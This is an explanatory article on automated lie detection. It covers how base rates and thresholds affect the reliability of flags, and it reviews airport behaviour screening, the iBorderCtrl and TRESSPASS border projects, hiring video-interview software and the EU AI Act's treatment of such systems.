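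Requiring two flags before acting would reduce the share of truthful people wrongly suspected from 65% to 26%, but it would also reduce the share of one-lie smugglers caught from 90% to 52%. Averaging the scores of all ten answers works very well on someone who lies in every answer, such as a volunteer playing a false identity. But if the threshold for the average lets 90% of truthful people through, it catches only about 25% of smugglers who lie once, because the lie affects only one of the ten scores. The detector would need a specificity of about 99% for each answer to clear 90% of truthful people under the one-flag rule.

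### Why balanced test sets hide the problem

Graham explains in *Deception detection research* that half of the statements in most deception experiments are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of the studies of human judges, calls this even split ubiquitous. The design is sensible for measuring how well a detector separates lies from truthful statements, because neither class dominates the result.

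When half the people in an experiment are lying and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 75%, its accuracy and positive predictive value are also 75%. A reader can easily take "75% accurate" to mean that three out of four people it flags are lying, which is true in that experiment. If only one person in 1,000 is lying, accuracy is still 75%, but only 0.3% of the people it flags are lying.

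Few real situations have so many liars. Graham describes an experiment in which the communication researcher Timothy Levine gave 126 students a chance to cheat at a trivia game for money. A partner secretly working for the researchers encouraged them to look at the answers. Thirty students cheated, and 12 of those confessed when an interviewer asked, so even with this encouragement and money to gain, only 18 of the 114 denials (16%) were lies. A detector with 75% sensitivity and specificity, applied to these denials, would flag about 14 of the 18 liars and 24 of the 96 honest students, so only 36% of the students it flagged would be liars.

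Accuracy also misleads when a test set is lopsided, because a classifier can score well by always giving the more common answer. Always answering "lie" scores 82% on *Box of Lies*, and always answering "truthful" would score 99.9% on the 100,000 travellers. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* recommends that researchers report accuracy on lies and truths separately and state the proportion of each. Readers can then use Bayes' rule with their own base rate.

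### The veracity effect

The overall accuracy of a detector whose sensitivity and specificity are equal stays the same whatever the share of lies. Human judges are different, because they do better on truths than on lies. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, calls this the veracity effect. A formula that Levine developed with Hee Sun Park predicts what this does to overall accuracy:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

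In Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments*, people correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies. At those rates, their overall accuracy is 54% if half of the statements are lies. If only one in ten is a lie, accuracy rises to about 60%, although the judges are no better at telling lies from truths, and the share of their accusations that are right falls from 55% to 12%.

*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Serota, Park and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants, that varied the share of lies in live conversations. Accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages, as the formula predicts, with an average correlation of 0.61. *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* predicts accuracy near 100% in settings where almost everyone is honest.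 A judge can reach that accuracy by believing everyone, but would then catch no liars.

Accuracy falls as lies become rarer when a judge tends to disbelieve people, as the Gemini model that Markowitz and Levine tested in 2025 did in interrogations. They also varied the share of lies, using longer interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy. Cohen reports in *Can AI detect when a person is lying* that the model was right about 42.7% of the time on these interviews, and 15.9% when lies were as rare as in real life.

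The second figure could be lower even if the model behaved the same way in both tests, though Cohen takes it as a sign that the model struggles when lies are harder to spot. Suppose that half of the people lied in the first test and one in ten in the second. A model that correctly labelled 76% of lies and 9% of truths in each test would produce both scores. It would do worse than a coin toss in either test, since it labels truthful people as liars more often than it does actual liars, but the shortfall looks modest in the balanced test.

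A later experiment with written statements shows that this bias can shift easily without a change in accuracy. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four language models passages from the literature on one of seven theories of deception, then asked them to judge 700 statements as truthful or deceptive. With or without the passages, the models judged about 54.5% of the statements correctly. But models guided by the verifiability approach, which looks for details that someone could check, labelled only 32.2% of statements truthful. Models guided by Levine's own truth-default theory, which holds that people are mostly honest, labelled 88.1% truthful.

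Assuming both versions had the average accuracy when half of the statements were lies, the suspicious one caught 72% of lies and correctly judged 37% of truths, while the trusting one caught 16% of lies and correctly judged 93% of truths. If only one statement in ten were a lie, the suspicious version would be 40% accurate and the trusting version 85%. Detectors with the same accuracy on a balanced test can therefore differ widely in accuracy when most people are telling the truth.

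### Following up a flag with an interview

Most screening plans call for a further check before treating a flagged person as a liar. In the design that Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik describe, a border guard questions the travellers who seem to have lied. How much this second stage helps depends on its accuracy. The table starts with the 75 liars and 24,975 truthful people whom the detector flagged among 100,000 travellers, and assumes that the two stages' errors are independent.

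| Second stage | Liars still under suspicion | Truthful people still under suspicion | Share of suspects who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 24,975 | 0.3% |
| An ordinary human judge (47% of lies and 61% of truths correct) | 35 | 9,740 | 0.4% |
| Another detector (75% of each correct) | 56 | 6,244 | 0.9% |
| A thorough investigation (90% of lies and 99.9% of truths correct) | 68 | 25 | 73% |

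A guard who relies on how people look and sound gains almost nothing and lets more than half of the detected liars go. The investigation works only because it is very accurate in its own right, and that accuracy must come from something like searching the luggage or calling the hotel.

The detector can still help decide whom to investigate. A random selection of 25,050 travellers would include about 25 liars, while the 25,050 the detector flags include 75. An agency that would otherwise pick people at random finds three times as many liars with the same number of interviews. But at ten minutes each, those interviews would take 4,175 hours, nearly all of it spent on truthful people, and the detector would still miss 25 liars.

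Assuming that the two stages make independent errors overstates how much the second stage helps. A traveller whom the software flags for being nervous will probably look nervous to the guard too, and a guard who knows about the flag may be more inclined to think the traveller is lying. If the guard agreed with every flag, the share of liars among the suspects would stay at 0.3%.

Doctors successfully screen in two stages, for instance by following a mammogram with a biopsy. The National Research Council pointed out that this works because the biopsy is more accurate, and that the polygraph had no comparable follow-up test, so the alternative was to fully investigate everyone who failed. Agencies could spend less on investigations by making the test easier to pass, but more spies would then pass too. As far as the council could tell, further investigation at the Department of Energy almost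 always cleared people who had failed the polygraph, unless they had confessed during the examination.

### Raising the threshold

Raising the threshold until false alarms become rare also lowers sensitivity. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a detector with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity has average scores for lies and truths about 1.35 standard deviations apart. The table shows how much sensitivity falls when that gap stays the same and only the threshold changes, with 100 liars among 100,000 travellers.

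| Specificity | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75 | 24,975 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 53 | 9,990 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 16 | 999 | 1.6% |
| 99.9% | 4 | 100 | 3.9% |

At 99.9% specificity, the detector misses 96 of the 100 liars and is still wrong about 96% of the people it flags. The share of correct flags is below the 50% calculated earlier for that specificity because sensitivity has dropped from 75% to 4%. On the same assumptions, for half of the flags to be right, the threshold would have to be so high that the detector caught only about one liar in 100,000. Bell curves are unreliable that far from the average, but the calculation does show that adjusting the threshold can't make up for weak separation between liars and truth-tellers.

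A high threshold also makes a pass nearly worthless as evidence of honesty. Because so few people failed polygraph tests, the National Research Council thought that several agencies had set high thresholds. In one set of 8,784 examinations by the Department of Defense, only 290 people (3%) reacted significantly or provided substantive information. Yet the council found that officials widely regarded a pass as clearing an employee of suspicion. At the stricter threshold in the council's hypothetical example, a spy has an 80% chance of passing each test and, if the results are independent, a 51% chance of passing three in a row. The FBI agent Robert Hanssen spied for years, and the council thought that three polygraph tests in 15 years would probably not have exposed him before he did considerable damage.

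Screening may have benefits that don't depend on catching anyone. Spies might avoid a job that requires a polygraph test, and some people confess when they believe the machine works. The council considered both effects likely but was struck by how little research existed on deterrence. Both effects depend on people believing in the test, so a test with no accuracy could produce them as long as people believed in it.

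### Testing only suspects

Restricting the detector to people already under suspicion is the strongest of these remedies, because it raises the base rate of liars among those tested. If other evidence gives a suspect a 50% chance of being guilty, a flag from the 75% detector raises that chance to 75%. For a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the liars, the council calculated that 81% of flags would be right among such suspects, compared with 0.4% in a group with one liar in 1,000.

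A detector used only on suspects misses all the other liars. Suppose that tip-offs and ticket records pick out 200 of the 100,000 travellers, and 20 of those are liars. The detector flags 15 of the liars and 45 of the other 180 people, so 25% of its flags are right, but the 80 liars whom nobody suspected are never tested. The tip-offs and ticket records raised the share of liars a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, and the share among the people flagged is only 2.5 times higher, at 25%. Officers could also search all 200 bags, which would catch the five liars the detector missed but take 140 more searches.

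Testing fewer people makes a positive result more reliable only if those people are more likely to be lying. A commission that reviewed FBI security recommended polygraph tests only for staff who could do the most harm, and claimed that this would minimise the risk of false positives. The council objected that it would reduce the number of false positives but not the chance that any one positive result was false, since having access to important secrets doesn't make someone a likely spy.

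Even with the higher base rate, the 75% detector still flags one truthful suspect in four, and a flag in a criminal case can do much more harm than a wait at an airport. The calculation assumes that the other evidence is independent of the detector. If the police suspected a man because he seemed nervous, and the software flags him for the same nervousness, the flag hardly changes the probability that he is guilty.

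### When the inputs are uncertain

All of these results depend on the base rate, which the council noted is never known in a screening programme. The council could only suggest rough limits. The FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, though others may have escaped notice. The rate also depends on the question, since far more employees will have told a spouse something secret than worked for a foreign power.

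Surveys of everyday lying are little help in estimating how many travellers lie about the contents of a suitcase, partly because most everyday lies are white lies. In one survey that Graham cites, 1,000 American adults reported an average of 1.65 lies a day, but most said they rarely lied, and a few prolific liars accounted for much of the average.

An agency also cannot work out the base rate from the number of flags. The 75% detector flags a share 0.25 + 0.5b of everyone tested, where b is the base rate. If it flags 26% of travellers, the formula implies that 2% are lying. But if its specificity is actually 74%, it would flag 26% of a crowd in which nobody lies. When one traveller in 1,000 is lying, this one-point error in specificity makes the estimated number of liars about 20 times the true number.

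Errors of that size are almost certain, because sensitivity and specificity can change with the people tested. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a review of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests found that in about one in three, sensitivity or specificity varied with how common the condition was. Specificity was lower where the condition was more common. In *Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires*, researchers tested ordinary primary care patients against two pairs of cut-offs recommended for detecting a disorder of distressing bodily symptoms. The first pair identified 9% of the patients as having the disorder and the second 23%. The first pair's published accuracy, which came from settings where the disorder was common, was incompatible with the new results.

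If lie detection followed the same pattern, specificity would improve in a mostly honest crowd. This could happen if ordinary travellers are more relaxed than suspects. But a truthful traveller may be exhausted, late or frightened of officials, while truthful participants in a laboratory have little to fear. Mass screening is also often unstructured, and Matthias Gamer told the University of Würzburg that this drastically increases false positives. The National Research Council expected polygraph accuracy to be lower in real screening than in studies of specific incidents. It also cited evidence that truthful people may react like liars when others believe they are guilty, so accuracy could fall among suspects too.

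The effect of a change in specificity depends on how common lying is among the people tested. If half of a group of suspects are guilty and specificity falls from 75% to 65%, the share of flags that are correct drops from 75% to 68%. If one in 1,000 travellers is lying and specificity rises from 75% to 85%, that share rises from 0.3% to 0.5%.

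## Systems used at borders, in airports and in hiring

Border posts and airports provide little evidence of how often a detector is right about real travellers, because officers search the people it flags and let the rest go. They should otherwise be the best places to collect such evidence.

Suppose a system flags 500 of 10,000 travellers, and officers search them and find contraband on ten. The other 9,500 leave without a search. If five of those were smugglers, the system caught ten of 15, or 67%. If 190 were, it caught ten of 200, or 5%, which is what picking 500 travellers at random would achieve. The search records would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, officers would also have to search 500 of the cleared travellers, chosen at random. They could expect to find about ten smugglers if the system is useless, and probably none if it works well.

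Even the ten finds are weak evidence that the smugglers' faces revealed them, since an officer may have searched a bag because of a tip-off or an odd ticket. Carrying contraband is also a poor measure of lying, because people can carry it unknowingly and a traveller without any can lie about the purpose of the trip.

### Behaviour screening at US airports

The largest programme of this kind, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), used human observers instead of classifiers. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) launched it in 2007. According to *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, an article in The Skeptic, SPOT trained officers to look for 94 signs, including micro-expressions, and had cost $900 million by 2013. The article also reports that the TSA deployed the programme without scientific validation and that it led to racial profiling.

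The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results several times. Its 2010 report covered 2004 to 2008, including trials before the national launch. Officers had sent about 152,000 passengers for extra screening, and police arrested about 1,100 of them. Common reasons for arrest were immigration status, outstanding warrants and false documents, although the programme was meant to find people who threatened aircraft. Nobody could tell whether the 0.7% arrest rate was high, because other passengers had not been searched in the same way for comparison.

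The same report contains rare evidence of possible misses. At least 16 people whom the authorities later linked to terrorist plots had passed through airports that used the programme. Investigators knew about these people only because of the plots, and couldn't establish whether behaviour officers had seen them.

The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent, compared passengers picked by TSA officers with passengers chosen at random, and concluded in 2011 that the officers' picks were much more likely to turn out to be high-risk. This is the right kind of test, provided officers search both groups equally thoroughly. But in its 2013 report, *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities*, the GAO judged the results inconclusive because of weaknesses in the design and data. The department stood by its study and rejected the recommendation to limit funding. By 2017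 the TSA had cut its list to 36 signs, and the GAO found valid evidence for only eight of them.

### The iBorderCtrl interview

The European project iBorderCtrl used a classifier in place of a human observer. It ran from September 2016 to August 2019 with 13 partners, and the European Union paid its full cost of €4.5 million, according to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*.

The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes the procedure. Before leaving home, a traveller uploaded a picture of their passport and answered questions from an animated man in a navy uniform while the webcam recorded their face. The traveller then received a QR code, which a guard scanned at the border. The guard also took fingerprints, compared the traveller's face with the passport, and saw a score out of 100 for truthfulness. Travellers with enough suspicious answers counted as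 medium or high risk.

The developers, based mainly at Manchester Metropolitan University, adapted an older program of theirs called Silent Talker. O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, explain how it works:

1. Small neural networks find the head and eyes in each frame and record their state, such as whether the left eye is half closed.
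2. The program summarises each second of video as 38 numbers.
3. Another network gives that second a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive).
4. The program averages the scores over an answer. It calls an average of −0.05 or less truthful, one of +0.05 or more deceptive, and anything in between unknown.

The researchers trained the system on 32 volunteers who acted out a trip to the airport. At this stage, the avatar that questioned them was a still picture with a synthetic voice, and a researcher controlled its questions.

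| | 15 truthful volunteers | 17 deceptive volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Their own | A fake name and a short life history |
| Friend or relative who could vouch for them | A real one | An invented one |
| Suitcase | Ordinary holiday items | The same items, but with a mock drug package, infectious sample or forbidden seeds in the perfume box |

As in Khan and colleagues' border interviews, the network could have learned to detect the effort of recalling a borrowed identity.

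In the first test, one-second slices from the same interview could appear in both the training and test data, and accuracy reached about 97%. The developers then did nine runs, each time leaving one truthful and one deceptive volunteer out of the training data and testing on them. Accuracy fell to 75.55% for the truthful volunteers and 73.66% for the deceptive ones. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik used these rates in their screening calculation.

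Those averages combine very uneven results. Five of the nine deceptive volunteers scored 100%, but another scored 10%, meaning that the program judged nearly all of that person's lies to be true. The 95% confidence interval for the deceptive average runs from about 47% to 100%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Each interview had 13 answers, so scores of 10% and 90% can't be shares of all of them. Those scores would make sense if the researchers left out answers that the program classified as unknown, which could make the program look more accurate than a guard would find it.

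The volunteers' sex may also have helped the system classify them. It was one of the 38 inputs, according to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik. Twelve of the 15 truthful volunteers were men, compared with 10 of the 17 deceptive ones. Classifying every man as truthful and every woman as deceptive would have been correct for 19 of the 32 volunteers, or 59%.

### The developers' case and its critics

O'Shea and colleagues designed Silent Talker to meet the objection that no single movement reveals a lie. The network uses combinations of many tiny movements, and they argue that this protects it from psychologists' mistakes about particular cues. They also argue on practical grounds that human interviewers get tired and disagree with one another, and that an interview at home takes up no time at the border. They used raw data and didn't tune the network, and they expected a larger, more varied group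 of volunteers to improve its accuracy on new people.

In 2018 the team behind the EU pilot hoped to raise accuracy from 76% to 85%, according to Biometric Update's *EU to pilot AI facial analysis to catch dishonest travelers*. But a related study by Khan and colleagues, with 100 volunteers, reached only 72% to 78%. It had three times as many participants as the earlier study but similar accuracy, though the two studies used different classifiers. In Communications of the ACM's *Detecting Deception*, Khan conceded that relying on lies that participants were told to tell was a major limitation.

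Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik argue that the original dataset was much smaller than it looked. It contained 86,586 one-second slices, but slices from one person resemble each other, so the effective sample in each run was 30 people. With 38 inputs, a flexible network can fit so few people closely without learning anything that applies to others.

They also object that the camera took 30 frames a second, whereas researchers typically film micro-expressions at 200. This matters less if the useful signals are blinks and head turns, as the developers maintain. Their criticism of the underlying reasoning is harder to answer. The project relied on the assumptions that illegal crossers lie, that lying puts people in a particular mental state, and that this state moves everyone's face in similar ways. Letting a network choose the cues doesn't remove these assumptions.

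### The trials at the border

The project also held trials in Hungary, Latvia and Greece, and accounts of them conflict. CORDIS's official summary, *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, describes extensive tests in two phases, in which border guards evaluated the system. It calls some of the results promising but does not give the accuracy or the number of participants. The home affairs commissioner, Johansson (2020), reported in *Parliamentary question* in March of that year that the trials had involved only project staff and that the project had never planned to pilot a working system.

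A reporter for The Intercept took the test before crossing from Serbia to Hungary in 2019. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system marked four answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian officer said further checks were advisable based on the result, but nobody carried them out. The reporter got her results only by filing a request under European privacy law.

The system wrongly flagged four of the reporter's 16 answers, which is what the laboratory false alarm rate of about 24% would predict. This result is consistent with the developers' accuracy figure, but even at that accuracy, the system would wrongly flag about one in four of an honest traveller's answers.

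Neither trials with project staff nor trials with ordinary travellers would provide a useful measure of accuracy. The staff were not lying to get across a real border, and the researchers would have needed to find out independently which travellers had lied. Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl* reports that the Commission later admitted the project hadn't evaluated what share of people the system classed as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it made more mistakes about some groups than others.

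### The court case over the documents

Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued in March 2019 for the project's unpublished reports on ethics, law and reliability. The EU's research agency refused to release them in full, arguing that disclosure would harm the companies involved.

In December 2021 the EU's General Court ordered partial access to the iBorderCtrl documents. It opened passages that discussed lie-detection technology in general, but kept details of iBorderCtrl's own tools confidential to protect commercial interests, including details of their false positives and the risk of discrimination. Breyer appealed, arguing that the public interest outweighed the commercial ones. The Court of Justice rejected full access on 7 September 2023, in a ruling that DeBandt's *Breyer Case* summarises. The case concerned access to the documents, so the judges did not decide whether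 the detector worked.

Breyer obtained about 45 documents, many of them heavily redacted. AlgorithmWatch later requested more and found that one described an aim to move "onto real products on the market", which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of iBorderCtrl as pure research. Because of the secrecy, the only published accuracy figures come from researchers who helped develop the technology and had a company selling it. Outside scientists can't check the results without the recordings. More than five years after the project ended, they still lacked the reports on the border trials.

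Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik found little information about the outcomes of two other trials. The UK Border Agency tested facial and thermal analysis in 2011, and AVATAR, an automated interviewer that tracks the eyes, was piloted in Romania in 2014.

### Technology to support an interviewer

A later EU project, TRESSPASS (2018–2021), kept a human interviewer and used software to monitor the traveller. The Dutch research institute TNO and the company VicarVision developed the project's Multi-Modal Communication Analysis Tool (MMCAT), which recorded posture, head movements and small facial expressions. The tool became controversial in 2026, when Dutch journalists investigated European border research.

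MMCAT's makers deny that it was a lie detector. They told journalists that it detected physical behaviour which might help a guard uncover truths, half-truths and lies. In Investico's *Verantwoording onderzoek AI aan de Europese buitengrens*, the psychologist Bruno Verschuere replies that a lie detector is any test that uses a signal or measurement to tell truth from lies, and that MMCAT clearly qualifies. A project report quoted by AlgorithmWatch supports his view, describing the movements as possible indicators of "insincerity or nervousness" that could affect a traveller's risk level.

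TNO's *Technologische ondersteuning van interviews in TRESSPASS* defends behavioural lie detection at borders. It argues that critics often ignore what a good system would include: a trained interviewer, attention mainly to what people say, and a baseline of each traveller's normal behaviour. It adds that lower accuracy can still be useful because a border interview isn't a trial.

A personal baseline would help with people who always blink a lot, but not with an honest traveller who starts blinking more when the questions become accusing. TNO describes the interview as the step that decides whether a traveller may continue or faces detention.

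TNO tested MMCAT on volunteers to study whether guards would accept such technology. The study required a tool that seemed credible to the guards, so their approval would not be evidence that it helped them recognise lies.

That summer, a Dutch member of the European Parliament asked about MMCAT, and the migration commissioner, Magnus Brunner, answered that funding research didn't imply deployment (Eunews, 2026). Brunner also wrote that the Commission had not funded projects "specifically developing 'lie detectors'" for border checks. This can be true of iBorderCtrl only because lie detection was one of its several components.

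### How a verdict changes people's accusations

If a guard makes the final decision, the outcome depends on how people respond to a machine's result. von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested this with written statements rather than faces. They asked people to write one true and one false description of their weekend plans, and trained a language model to tell the true ones from the false ones. The model was 67% accurate. It flagged 81% of the lies, but also 47% of the truths.

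Another 2,040 people each judged one statement, knowing that half were lies. They earned 50p for a correct answer, and the writer could lose a bonus if accused of lying. Some judges worked without the algorithm, some always saw its prediction, and some could buy the prediction for 5p. The rates for lies and truths below are calculated from the published results.

| | No algorithm | Verdict always shown | Verdict for sale |
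|---|---|---|---|
| Statements called lies | 19% | 30% | 32% |
| Lies called lies | 16% | 37% | 33% |
| Truths called lies | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Overall accuracy | 46% | 56% | 51% |

Showing everyone the algorithm's verdict more than doubled the share of lies that people caught and hardly changed the number of false accusations. When the algorithm classified a statement as a lie, judges agreed only 40% of the time, but 85% of those who had chosen to buy the verdict agreed.

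Buyers seem to have accused more often because of the verdict itself, not because they were more suspicious people. To test this, the researchers let a fourth group ask for the verdict and then told them it was unavailable. Those who had asked accused 28% of writers, against 21% for those who hadn't, a difference that chance could explain.

Border guards face different pressures than online volunteers with 50p at stake. Guards may be less reluctant to accuse strangers, or may fear blame for ignoring a warning. But the experiment shows that a human decision-maker won't necessarily filter out the machine's mistakes, and that how people obtain a verdict can matter as much as its accuracy.

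### Video interviews for jobs

In hiring, an employer can observe the people it hires but rarely learns whether the applicants it rejected were honest. A system that wrongly rejects every nervous applicant could look successful for years, because nobody checks how those people behave in their next jobs.

Twyman, Pentland and Spitzley (2018), in *Deception Detection in Online Automated Job Interviews*, designed a system that records answers to fixed questions and derives indicators of truthfulness from the video. They tested a prototype in a job interview scenario and reported that the idea had potential. This is a laboratory result, and a polished account of a modest achievement is a much less clearly defined target for lie detection than a false name.

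Companies that sell video interviews more often claim to measure qualities such as reliability or integrity than to detect lies. The question of when such an assessment becomes a lie detector came up in *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation*, a proposed class action filed in Massachusetts in 2023. Brendan Baker, a job applicant, had recorded a video interview for the pharmacy chain CVS on a platform run by HireVue. The suit alleged that software analysed applicants' facial expressions, eye contact and voices, and that CVS used the results to help judge their honesty.

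Massachusetts forbids employers to use lie detectors in hiring and requires job applications to carry a notice of that rule. Its definition covers any device whose results an examiner uses for the purpose of "purporting to assist" in detecting deception or assessing honesty, so an employer could break the law with a device that doesn't work. In February 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss a job applicant's suit against CVS over its use of HireVue's video interview software. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish what the software measured or how accurate it was. HireVue had announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces.

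### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats workplaces and borders differently. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants, so software that scored an applicant's fear in a video interview would break it. It is less clear whether the ban covers a program that classifies people as deceptive directly from their facial movements, because the ban mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers both emotions and intentions.

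The Act permits both lie detectors and emotion recognition at borders, and AlgorithmWatch criticises it for not banning them. The Act classes "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk when police, migration or border authorities use them, and emotion recognition as high-risk wherever it remains legal. Developers of high-risk systems must document their accuracy, use data that suitably represent the people and setting the system is for, and allow for human oversight. Developers of a detector trained on 32 role-playing volunteers would have trouble meeting the data requirement.

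The Act's original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The Act exempts research and development before a system goes on the market or into use, but not testing in real-world conditions, such as trying out a detector on travellers at a border post.
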